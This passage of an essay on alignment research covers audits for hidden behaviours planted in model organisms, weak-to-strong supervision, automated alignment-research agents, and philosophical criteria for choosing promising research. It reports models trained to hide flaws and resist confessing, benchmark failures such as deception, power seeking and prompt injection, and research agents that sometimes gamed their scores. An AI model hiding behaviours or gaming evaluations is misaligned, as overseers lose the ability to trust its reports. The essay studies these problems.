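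An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run was a success if any guess was right, and the team did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of text outside the chat format.

Tools that examine a model's internals were less effective overall but sometimes made a large difference. An agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words.

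Success also depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents, but in only 22.2% on the hardest kind, which had learned it from conversations and had tougher training against confessing. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only on the easiest models would have made the tools seem far more effective than they were on harder ones.

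### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to this research is that a planted flaw may differ from one that arises on its own. Like Hugo de Vries's evening primroses, a model organism could be unusual in ways nobody has noticed. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* already raised this objection, and its remedy was to plant flaws in many different ways and look for findings that hold for all of them.

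In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of three harmless habits: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily tools could find a habit still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed with the habit and the tool.

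In the most realistic of the seven methods, the team mixed the habit into the data for a normal stage of the model's training. The tools often did worse on these models than on the others. They usually did much worse still when a fresh model had learned the habit from the outputs of a model that already had it. Tests on ordinary model organisms may therefore overstate how well the tools would work on natural flaws, though all these models had only about a billion parameters.

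Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when someone asks, for example, whether to buy a car. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and another AI could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. One model answered yes or no and could no longer explain its answers.

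This damage can make a flaw harder to find. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models by another method, the models regained much of their lost quality. Results from one tool, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, then improved most on the models that had recovered most. The researchers found a similar pattern in 19 models from the collection with the cake and submarine habits.

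Their remedy is to blend the flawed model with the original. If $W_0$ stands for the original model's weights and $W_1$ for the flawed model's, the blend is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1.$$

The flaw and any damage are at full strength when $q = 1$ and gone when $q = 0$. A researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the flaw but removes most of the damage.

Ordinary planting methods can make a flaw easier or harder to find than a natural one, so researchers can't correct a tool's success rate by subtracting a fixed amount. They can still use model organisms to show that a tool fails, or to compare two tools on the same models. They have much less reason to trust the success rate as a forecast of how often the tool will find natural flaws.

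Some experimenters plant flaws less directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained one model only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, then tested whether it would also agree with users who were wrong. This is closer to how a developer might cause the flaw by accident.

### Letting a weak model supervise a strong one

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. In 2023 nobody could test what would happen then, because no model was far enough ahead of people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stand-in, in which a weak model takes the place of the human raters.

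Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI first trained a small model on correct answers to some task. This weak teacher then labelled new examples, often wrongly, and a much larger model trained on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

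Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student, a larger model, gets 90% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels instead, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches the teacher, 1 if it does as well as it did with correct labels, and negative if it does worse than the teacher. The score is less reliable when the gap is small. If the teacher had scored 88%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score would have changed the PGR by 0.5.

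A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would get a PGR of 0. It would resemble the reporter in the Alignment Research Center's vault problem that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has often learned how to do a task before anyone trains it on it. The teacher then only has to indicate what people want, and the student can use its own knowledge to do it.

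The students nearly always beat their teachers. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on a set of language tasks. On the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess puzzles, training in steps helped, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one. Neither method worked on every task.

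They also listed ways in which their analogy breaks down:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no such training in predicting small models, and the larger ones copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Copying may therefore be a bigger problem with human teachers.
- The students had already read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well. Nobody has written text that shows superhuman ability, so it may be harder to draw out of a model.
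- Small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people.
- Developers may build future models in ways that change how they learn.

The first two differences probably make the results look too good. Burns and colleagues checked the second in one small experiment, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a stronger image model that had never seen any labels. The student still did much better than its teacher. They suggested testing the analogy further by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

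*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and finds that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long. In the earlier OpenAI experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

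### Nine agents and one score

A program can calculate any method's PGR without anyone judging the idea behind it. Research tasks like this are *outcome-gradable*, meaning that an agreed measure can score success automatically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this property to give the problem to AI agents.

Wen's team used small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, then proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after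 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

In the earlier example, where the teacher scored 60% and the best possible student 90%, the human result would correspond to a student score of 66.9% and the agents' result to 89.1%. But the agents could request a score as often as they liked, so their best method may have been partly tailored to that particular test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also tested the methods on new tasks, which was a fairer check. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

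Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Anthropic's publicly released model Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the fuller account gives its PGR as 0.78.

A simplified version of the calculation helps explain the failure. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right about 70% of the time on similar examples. Before any training on the task, the large model gives answer B an 80% chance of being better. The combined odds of A against B are 0.2 × 0.7 to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.14 to 0.24. The method therefore changes the label to B, with 63% confidence, and trains the student on that.

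If the large model had considered A and B equally likely, the calculation would have returned the teacher's answer. Something similar happened in Anthropic's test, where the large model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that making the model answer with a single letter was too crude a way to measure those preferences. Letting it reason first might have helped. One failed attempt can't establish that the agents' ideas don't transfer, but it is a reason not to assume that a PGR of 0.97 on two small models means equal progress on large ones.

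### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. It covered ten failures that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents had up to 48 hours.

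The score worked much like PGR. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

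| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal and ignores what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
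| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents worked with five different small models and a different set of benchmarks for each failure, so a higher share doesn't mean researchers are closer to solving that failure in general.

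Chen and colleagues tested whether the improvements were real. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better for almost every failure when tested with Petri, a program in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour during a conversation. Agents that worked with only one benchmark, rather than several, did not find a method that generalised. These checks are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores alone, but the team did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

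They also tried the approach on a much larger model. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures combined. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt on a production model, but the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

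For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents also had many more tries, with roughly 150 scored methods per failure compared with one to seven human ideas. If people and agents had equally good ideas, the best of 5 human ideas and 150 agent ideas would come from an agent about 97% of the time.

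So the study can't establish that agents have better ideas than experienced researchers, but it is good evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Agents sometimes gamed the score in both the April and August studies, and the experimenters excluded the cases they caught.

### What scores leave out

Researchers can't take the agents' results as typical of what the agents would achieve on alignment research in general, because the tasks were chosen selectively. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" in April, and the August study was limited to failures with existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues narrowed their claim in a later version of the August study, dropping "reliably" from the title and limiting it to "well-characterized" failures.

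In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experimental work, because researchers can't settle its questions with an experiment or a formal proof. Christiano's failure stories are an example, since somebody has to judge whether each one is plausible. Carlsmith also hoped that automated experimental work would make it easier to automate conceptual work safely.

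Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between *crisp* tasks, where experts reliably agree on which answers are correct, and *fuzzy* tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They point out that crisp tasks often include fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

Researchers also need fuzzy judgement when they combine several scores. Suppose a model passes three safety tests, and each test has a 10% chance of being misleading. All three will mislead once in a thousand cases if the tests are independent, but this could happen as often as once in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. The benchmarks and audits in the August study could share this kind of weakness. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after a model has worked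 on its own for days, so a short test would miss them. Other failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too mild in earlier models for anyone to build one.

Anthropic had another reason for choosing weak-to-strong supervision. If researchers found a method that worked on every kind of task, they could use it to train agents for fuzzy research, where nobody can measure success. People's imperfect judgements would replace the weak teacher's labels.

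But they could no longer calculate the PGR, because the formula requires a score from training on correct answers, and nobody has a reliable set of correct answers for fuzzy tasks. They would have to predict from results on measurable tasks whether the method would carry over to fuzzy ones. Anthropic's test on Sonnet 4 failed at this kind of step, and the company found out only because it could still measure the result.

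## Criteria for judging whether an angle is promising

In April 2026, AI agents working on weak-to-strong supervision made rapid progress on small models, but one of their methods made no clear difference to a larger model. A researcher thinking of joining this work would have to judge how promising it still was. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for such judgements since the 1970s, and working scientists have shorter lists of their own.

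### How fast an idea solves problems

Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the largest number of significant problems, but that it is rational to pursue the one that is solving new problems fastest.

His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century most chemists explained reactions with *elective affinities*, the tendencies of substances to bond with particular others. That theory had gathered support for a century, while Dalton's had serious problems. But Dalton predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight and in simple multiples of them. Three grams of carbon, for example, combine with four grams of oxygen to form carbon monoxide and with eight to form carbon dioxide. Chemists could use such measurements to work out the relative weights of atoms, one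 element after another.

Fischer points out that a new idea has no record, so Laudan's criterion gives nobody a reason to be the first to work on it. A good or bad record also may not last. Particle physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and have looked for more new particles since without success. Their field looks slow if you count from 2012 and very successful if you count from 1950, and Laudan did not specify how far back to go. The rate at which an idea solves problems also depends on how many people work on it, so a good idea that everyone ignores will solve nothing.

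Weak-to-strong supervision looked excellent by Laudan's criterion in April 2026. But Laudan had no agreed way to count problems or weigh their importance, so his criterion can't be used to decide how much one failed test on a large model should count against a rapid gain on small ones.

### What an idea could lead to

In 1976, Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's record from its prospects. *Proven fertility* is what scientists have got out of a theory so far, which he treated as a reason to accept it. *Untested fertility* is what they might still get out of it, such as interesting extensions or links between separate fields. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom had the electron moving in circles. The possible extension to elliptical orbits was part of the model's untested fertility until Arnold Sommerfeld made it a few years later and explained fine details of hydrogen's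 spectrum.

McMullin avoids Laudan's problem with the first researcher because a new idea can have plenty of untested fertility, but he did not explain how to recognise it. Fischer also thinks he separated the two kinds of fertility too sharply, because a good record is some evidence about the future. That evidence is fallible. Bohr's model, for example, never worked properly for helium, and physicists replaced it in the 1920s.

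In 1992 Laurie Anne Whitt considered a theory's record as well as its analogies and experimental strategies, which a researcher can examine even if the theory has no record.

Her example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, which met all four of her conditions for a useful analogy. Astronomers understood the solar system well, and their theory of it was well established. Each part of it corresponded clearly to a part of the atom, with the sun as the nucleus and the planets as electrons. And nobody yet knew how far the resemblance went. An analogy is no longer a sign of promise once researchers have followed up everything it suggests.

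The philosopher Will Fleisher has noted that an analogy can be useful even when the theory behind it is wrong, because it still suggests what to test. Physicists learned a lot from where Rutherford's analogy between the atom and the solar system failed. According to the physics of the time, an orbiting electron should lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, and Bohr built his model to solve this problem.

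An experimental strategy includes the assumptions that make a theory testable. Dalton could weigh the hydrogen and oxygen in water but could not count the atoms, so he assumed the simplest combination, one atom of each. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so on this assumption an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. The correct figure is 16, because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, but Dalton's assumption gave chemists a number they could check against other compounds.

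Whitt considered a strategy more promising when varied evidence supports its assumptions, or when scientists can use a powerful new instrument. Fischer objects that Whitt didn't say what makes an instrument powerful.

Judged by her conditions for analogies, model organisms in alignment are weakest on the third, a clear correspondence. Researchers understand a planted flaw well because they planted it, but they are much less sure which of its features correspond to features of a flaw that arises naturally.

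### How well an idea might hang together

In 2014 Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed judging a theory by its *potential coherence*. A theory has more of it if researchers could probably remove its contradictions, connect its claims closely to each other and to neighbouring fields, and use it to explain things its rivals can't. Šešelja and Straßer compared a new theory to a painter's sketch, which can't compete with a finished painting but may already show that it will become a better one.

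Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory of continental drift was worth pursuing even though geologists had good reason not to accept it. Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which could explain both why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why similar fossils turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. The theory also connected geology with physics and seismology. Geologists had good reason not to accept it because nobody knew of a force that could push continents through the ocean floor. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock might move the continents, and geologists accepted drift in a different form in the 1960s.

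Potential coherence alone can't explain why anyone should keep working on a theory that is currently full of contradictions. Šešelja and Straßer therefore also required a *programmatic character*, meaning the theory comes with methods for working through its problems. Fischer sees a tension here, because the more closely a theory's claims depend on each other, the harder it is to change one of them.

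Ideas can also support each other without either being right. Many physicists were bothered that the Higgs boson's mass seems to require very finely adjusted numbers. The principle of *naturalness* is that such an adjustment needs an explanation. *Supersymmetry*, the theory that every known particle has an undiscovered partner, provides one. Supporters saw each idea as a reason to pursue the other, but experimenters have not found any of the partners.

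### When others may criticise the choice

In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) ask when it is fair to criticise scientists for their choice of question, rather than what makes a question promising. They propose two kinds of norm. The first says that if a question has some valuable feature, some of the scientists able to answer it should work on it, and the second that nobody should work on a question with some serious defect. For example, one could criticise virologists who were able to develop a vaccine in a pandemic and didn't try, or an experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily.

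The proposal is less helpful when stronger reasons override either kind of norm. For example, developing the vaccine may require harming animals, in which case one norm must override the other. Fischer notes that this calls for further norms about which should take priority. General norms also leave many choices open, since a scientist can help in a pandemic in many ways.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies something like the second norm to alignment. He recommends avoiding safety research that would also make AI systems more capable in general, so he prefers work on honesty (whether a model says what it believes) to work on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful simply by knowing more, which also makes it more capable.

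### Peirce's economy of research

Most projects have both merits and defects, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed weighing them as an investor would. He complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one costs time, energy and money. He called his approach the *economy of research*. Fischer writes the pursuitworthiness of a research project $R$ as

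$$PW(R) = EEG(R) - C(R).$$

$C(R)$ is the cost, and $EEG(R)$ is the *expected epistemic gain*, the amount of knowledge the project should produce on average. To calculate it, you list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

$$EEG(R) = \sum_i p(O_i)\cdot EG(O_i).$$

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. Project A would improve a tool for finding planted flaws in small models. Project B would look for a sign inside a model that reveals any kind of deception. The value of each result is the number of months of work the researcher would give up to have it.

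| Invented figures | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 10% |
| Value of a success | 10 months | 100 months |
| Value of a failed attempt | 1 month | 5 months |
| Expected gain | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 |
| Cost | 4 months | 6 months |
| Pursuitworthiness | 4.2 | 8.5 |

Project B ranks highest, although it will probably fail. One can test how firm this ranking is by changing one of B's figures at a time while holding the others fixed. The ranges are also invented.

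| Figure for project B | Range | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% to 20% | 0.9 to 18 |
| Value of a success | 60 to 150 months | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Value of a failed attempt | 2 to 8 months | 5.8 to 11.2 |
| Cost | 4 to 9 months | 5.5 to 10.5 |

Project A scores 4.2, and whether B beats it depends most on B's chance of success. B falls behind if that chance drops below about 5.5%, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for something that has never been tried. The value of a success matters almost as much, since B would also fall behind if a success were worth less than 57 months. A's cost doesn't affect the ranking, because A would score only 8.2 even if it were free.

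The formula can also mislead someone with a fixed amount of time. A project that takes 20 months and has a gain of 30 gets a score of 10, while one that takes 2 months and has a gain of 5 gets only 3. But in 20 months you could do ten of the small projects and gain 50. If there are enough small projects, gain per month is the better measure.

### Why the scores are not literal

The calculation works only because it expresses knowledge and cost in the same unit, and Fischer doubts that anyone can do this for real research. He also describes three kinds of uncertainty that affect the expected gain.

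A researcher usually doesn't know which outcome will occur. The probabilities are personal estimates, so two competent people can rank the same projects differently.

A researcher may also not know which outcomes are possible. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were calibrating a radio antenna and could not get rid of some background noise, which they thought might come from the pigeons living in it. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson had not been looking for this radiation, so they would have left it out of any sum over possible outcomes.

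The value of an outcome can change. The discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed the standard theory of particle physics but disappointed many physicists, who had hoped for signs of something beyond that theory.

The approach still settles some comparisons without numbers. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that one project is better than another if it offers the same expected gain for less effort, or a larger expected gain for the same effort. When both gain and effort differ, they leave the decision to informed judgement. The person judging should weigh qualities such as simplicity and explanatory power the same way as in past cases where the right choice seems clear.

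An angle can also be promising because any outcome would be informative. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists knew that without a Higgs boson, their theory would predict some probabilities above 1 at energies the collider could reach. So the collider had to find either the Higgs boson or something else that kept those probabilities from exceeding 1.

Few alignment projects can offer such a guarantee, but researchers can often make failure more informative. Raising the value of a failed attempt at project B from 5 months to 20 would add 13.5 to B's score, while doubling B's chance of success would add only 9.5. Paul Christiano designed his worst-case research with this in mind, and would count an explanation of why alignment is impossible as a success.

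### Experiments need criteria of their own

An attractive theory can be impractical to test. With current technology, physicists would need a collider about ten million kilometres in size to reach the energies at which gravity matters for particles. Even the next collider planned at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would need a 91-kilometre tunnel and cost at least $30 billion.

Philosophers have mostly judged theories and paid little attention to experiments. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives three reasons why it isn't enough to ask whether the theoretical question is good. Researchers can usually approach one question with several experiments, one facility can serve many questions, and a successful experiment can raise questions that nobody had thought of. He therefore recommends multipurpose facilities that build on existing practice.

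In 2026 he expanded this into a longer list. The first four criteria in the table concern what researchers could learn from an experiment, and the last two concern the resources it would require.

| Criterion | What it means | Example or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | The effect stands out from background noise | Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but others could not find his signal |
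| Precision | Repeated measurements agree closely | A precise result can still be far from the true value |
| Directness | The conclusion depends on few extra assumptions | Indirect evidence is fine if the assumptions are well established |
| Broad sensitivity | The experiment can register many kinds of effect | Unusually fast recorders on a radio telescope led to the surprise discovery of pulsars in 1967 |
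| Simplicity | Researchers can build and run it cheaply | A device the size of a small car tests the same theory as the Large Hadron Collider |
| Continuity | Researchers can reuse skills and equipment | A collider of a familiar type at CERN quickly outperformed a new type at Stanford |

These criteria often conflict. Physicists at Fermilab have measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, with unprecedented precision, but their experiment can do nothing else. Fischer bases the choice on the researcher's purpose. Someone testing a particular hypothesis should prioritize a clear signal and high precision, while someone exploring should accept less of both in exchange for broad sensitivity.

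In alignment, an experiment on planted flaws gives a clear signal because the experimenters know which flaws are there. Its evidence about natural flaws is indirect, because it relies on the assumption that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

Fischer took most of his criteria from physics, and they work best for comparing experiments on the same question. The small device is simpler than the collider but can't replace it, because the collider reaches much higher energies. When two experiments come from very different fields, he accepts that there may be no meaningful way to compare what researchers would learn from them.

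### Advice from working scientists

Biologists who train students have turned similar considerations into simpler rules. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, Alon (2009) plots problems by feasibility, such as how long the project should take, and interest, which he defines as the expected increase in knowledge. He then crosses out every problem that another beats on both axes, leaving what mathematicians call the *Pareto front*.

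For example, the method eliminates a three-year project with a modest result if a one-year project would teach more, but keeps both a one-year project with a modest result and a five-year project with a great one. It never converts time into knowledge, so it avoids the problem of units in Peirce's approach. However, it leaves several candidates. Projects A and B would both remain, because A takes less time and B has the larger expected gain.

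Alon chooses among the remaining problems by career stage. A new doctoral student needs an easy problem that builds confidence, while a postdoctoral researcher has little time and needs a feasible and interesting one. Someone starting a laboratory can take on a grand challenge that splits into many smaller projects. He also warns that many projects are both hard and uninteresting, partly because scientists assume that hard problems must be good.

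In Uri Alon's laboratory, newcomers may not commit to a problem during their first three months. They spend that time reading, discussing and planning. Alon argues that a project that seems to need months usually takes years, so each week spent choosing can save months later.

Alon thinks how interesting a problem is depends on the researcher. He suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth, because people do better work when it matters to them. This is sensible advice for avoiding fashion, but it ignores the consequences for others. A person alone on earth would have no reason to study how diseases spread. The question also suits alignment poorly, since many people enter that field because of what AI could do to others.

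Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his late mentor Christopher Walsh developed a course on choosing problems. In Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), Fischbach recommends spending months choosing a problem. He warns against picking one only because it is easy, joining a trend too late, and specialising so much that the result is no longer useful. In the Night Science podcast interview *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*, he suggests "dating" several ideas before settling on one.

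He also distinguishes between *fixed* parameters, the features of a project that you won't change, and *floating* ones, which you will. Someone interested in both AI and climate change might decide to apply AI to a particular climate problem. That fixes both the tool and the goal, and AI may turn out to be the wrong tool. If only the goal is fixed, the researcher can switch tools. But fixing nothing doesn't work either, because people struggle to start without any constraints. An alignment researcher who insists on detecting deception with one particular interpretability tool has fixed both the tool and the goal, and may get stuck if the tool doesn't suit the task.

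Fischbach's 2024 article in *Cell* adds an early *go/no-go experiment*. The researcher lists the assumptions that the project depends on, estimates how risky each one is, and uses the result of an early test to decide whether to continue. Suppose project B, which would take six months, starts with a one-month test that ends the project 60% of the time. The other five months of work then happen only 40% of the time, so the expected time falls from 6 months to 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 months. The saving is worthwhile only if the test rarely ends a project that would have succeeded.

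### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, often compare whole problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, defined each as a ratio, so that multiplying them makes the units cancel:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra researcher}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher}}$$

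Suppose solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, and a 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of it. If 100 people work on the problem, one more person adds 1% to resources, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 1 unit of good. If only 10 people work on it, one more adds 10%, which solves 1% and does 10 units.

Scoring problems higher for being neglected assumes that a given percentage increase in resources achieves as much in a small field as in a large one. That is reasonable if the first researchers solve the easiest parts, but not if nobody can make progress without a team of twenty or an expensive machine. People may also neglect a problem because they have good reason to think it is intractable, and in that case a high neglectedness score should lower the estimate of tractability.

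Researchers often use ratings instead of estimating ratios. In 2022 Hendrycks gave areas of AI safety one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Making models honest, averse to power, or able to make moral decisions each got three dots for importance and neglectedness and two for tractability. Automating research in moral philosophy got the same ratings, but only one dot for tractability. The four areas therefore differed only in tractability, which is hard to judge when almost nobody has worked on an area. Multiplying the dots would also mean little, because they have no units.

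Such ratings also go out of date. Hendrycks predicted that honesty would soon be less neglected. Four years later, deception and power seeking were among the ten failures that Anthropic's agents worked on.

He also asks how much general progress in AI would help with a problem. If developers will solve it just by making better models, an extra safety researcher adds little. Multiplying the three criteria accounts for this only if "good done" means good that would not have happened otherwise.

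### Where the lists agree and conflict

Nearly all these criteria weigh what researchers could learn or achieve against how hard it would be. Richard Hamming made the same comparison when he insisted on having a way to attack a problem, as did Peter Medawar when he advised picking the most important problem within reach. Even Whitt's analogies fit, because they make the work easier. The philosopher Rune Nyrup explains that a researcher who knows how to model one system can reuse that skill on another.

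The criteria conflict most clearly over whether to join a crowded field. Laudan would send a researcher to the field that is solving problems fastest, which is often crowded, while someone looking for neglected problems would avoid it. Comparing the number of problems solved per researcher removes part of the conflict. Suppose 300 people in one field solve 30 problems a year and ten people in another solve 4. The first field is faster overall, but each researcher in the second solves four times as many. This is an average, though, and the next person to join may find that the easy problems have already been solved.

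The lists also disagree about personal interest. Alon puts it first, but the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness leaves it out. Fleisher gives the example of a scientist choosing between two laboratories that study equally good theories. She works better when she can eat sandwiches, so she picks the laboratory near a sandwich shop. Fleisher doesn't count this as a proper reason for pursuing a theory, because its effect on research is too small to be worth considering. By the same reasoning, personal interest should count if it makes a large difference to the quality of someone's work over many years. Fischer would add that the interest is then a reason for that person to take up the problem. It doesn't make the problem more promising for anyone else.

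Researchers also have to weigh continuity against novelty. Building on existing methods saves money and makes a researcher more likely to finish. But those methods may not fit the central problem, and if everyone in a field reuses them, questions that need new methods may be neglected. How much continuity to give up depends on how far the existing methods fall short, so it can't be settled by a list of criteria.

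### When trying an idea becomes cheap

AI changes the costs in these comparisons. Fischer expects it to make research much cheaper in many fields and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its predictions also give biologists plausible hypotheses to test. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, AI agents cost far less per hour than human researchers.

More long shots are worth trying when each attempt takes less effort. An idea with a 1% chance of producing something worth 100 months of work has an expected gain of one month. It isn't worth pursuing if an attempt takes six months, but it is if agents can cut that to the equivalent of two weeks. When the effort is small enough and a program can check the results, researchers hardly need to choose among ideas. OpenAI worked roughly this way in October 2026, when its models tried far more open problems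 than they solved.

Alon's three-month rule makes less sense for such problems. It assumes that a project takes much longer to carry out than to choose, but an agent can test some ideas in an afternoon. The rule still fits a project that would take a person years or tie up an expensive laboratory.

Agents speed up the work of a project more than they speed up checking the results. Suppose a project takes four months of work and two months of expert judgement about what the results mean. If agents cut the work time by 95%, the total falls from 6 months to 2.2, a reduction of 63%. If a program can score the results instead of experts, nearly all of the six months is saved. Agents also add to the flood of hypotheses that Peirce described, and people still have to sort through the ones that no program can score.

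AI can also help researchers sort promising angles from unpromising ones. Anthropic's *Claude で科学的問題 選択スキルを使用する方法* describes a workflow, based on Fischbach's framework, in which Claude helps a scientist generate ideas, assess the risk of each assumption and decide when to change direction. But the choice of a research direction is hard to check, so the scientist may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

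Neglectedness is also harder to measure when AI agents do research, because the number of people working on a problem may not indicate how much work agents are doing on it. A problem with only five researchers may be getting thousands of hours of work from agents.

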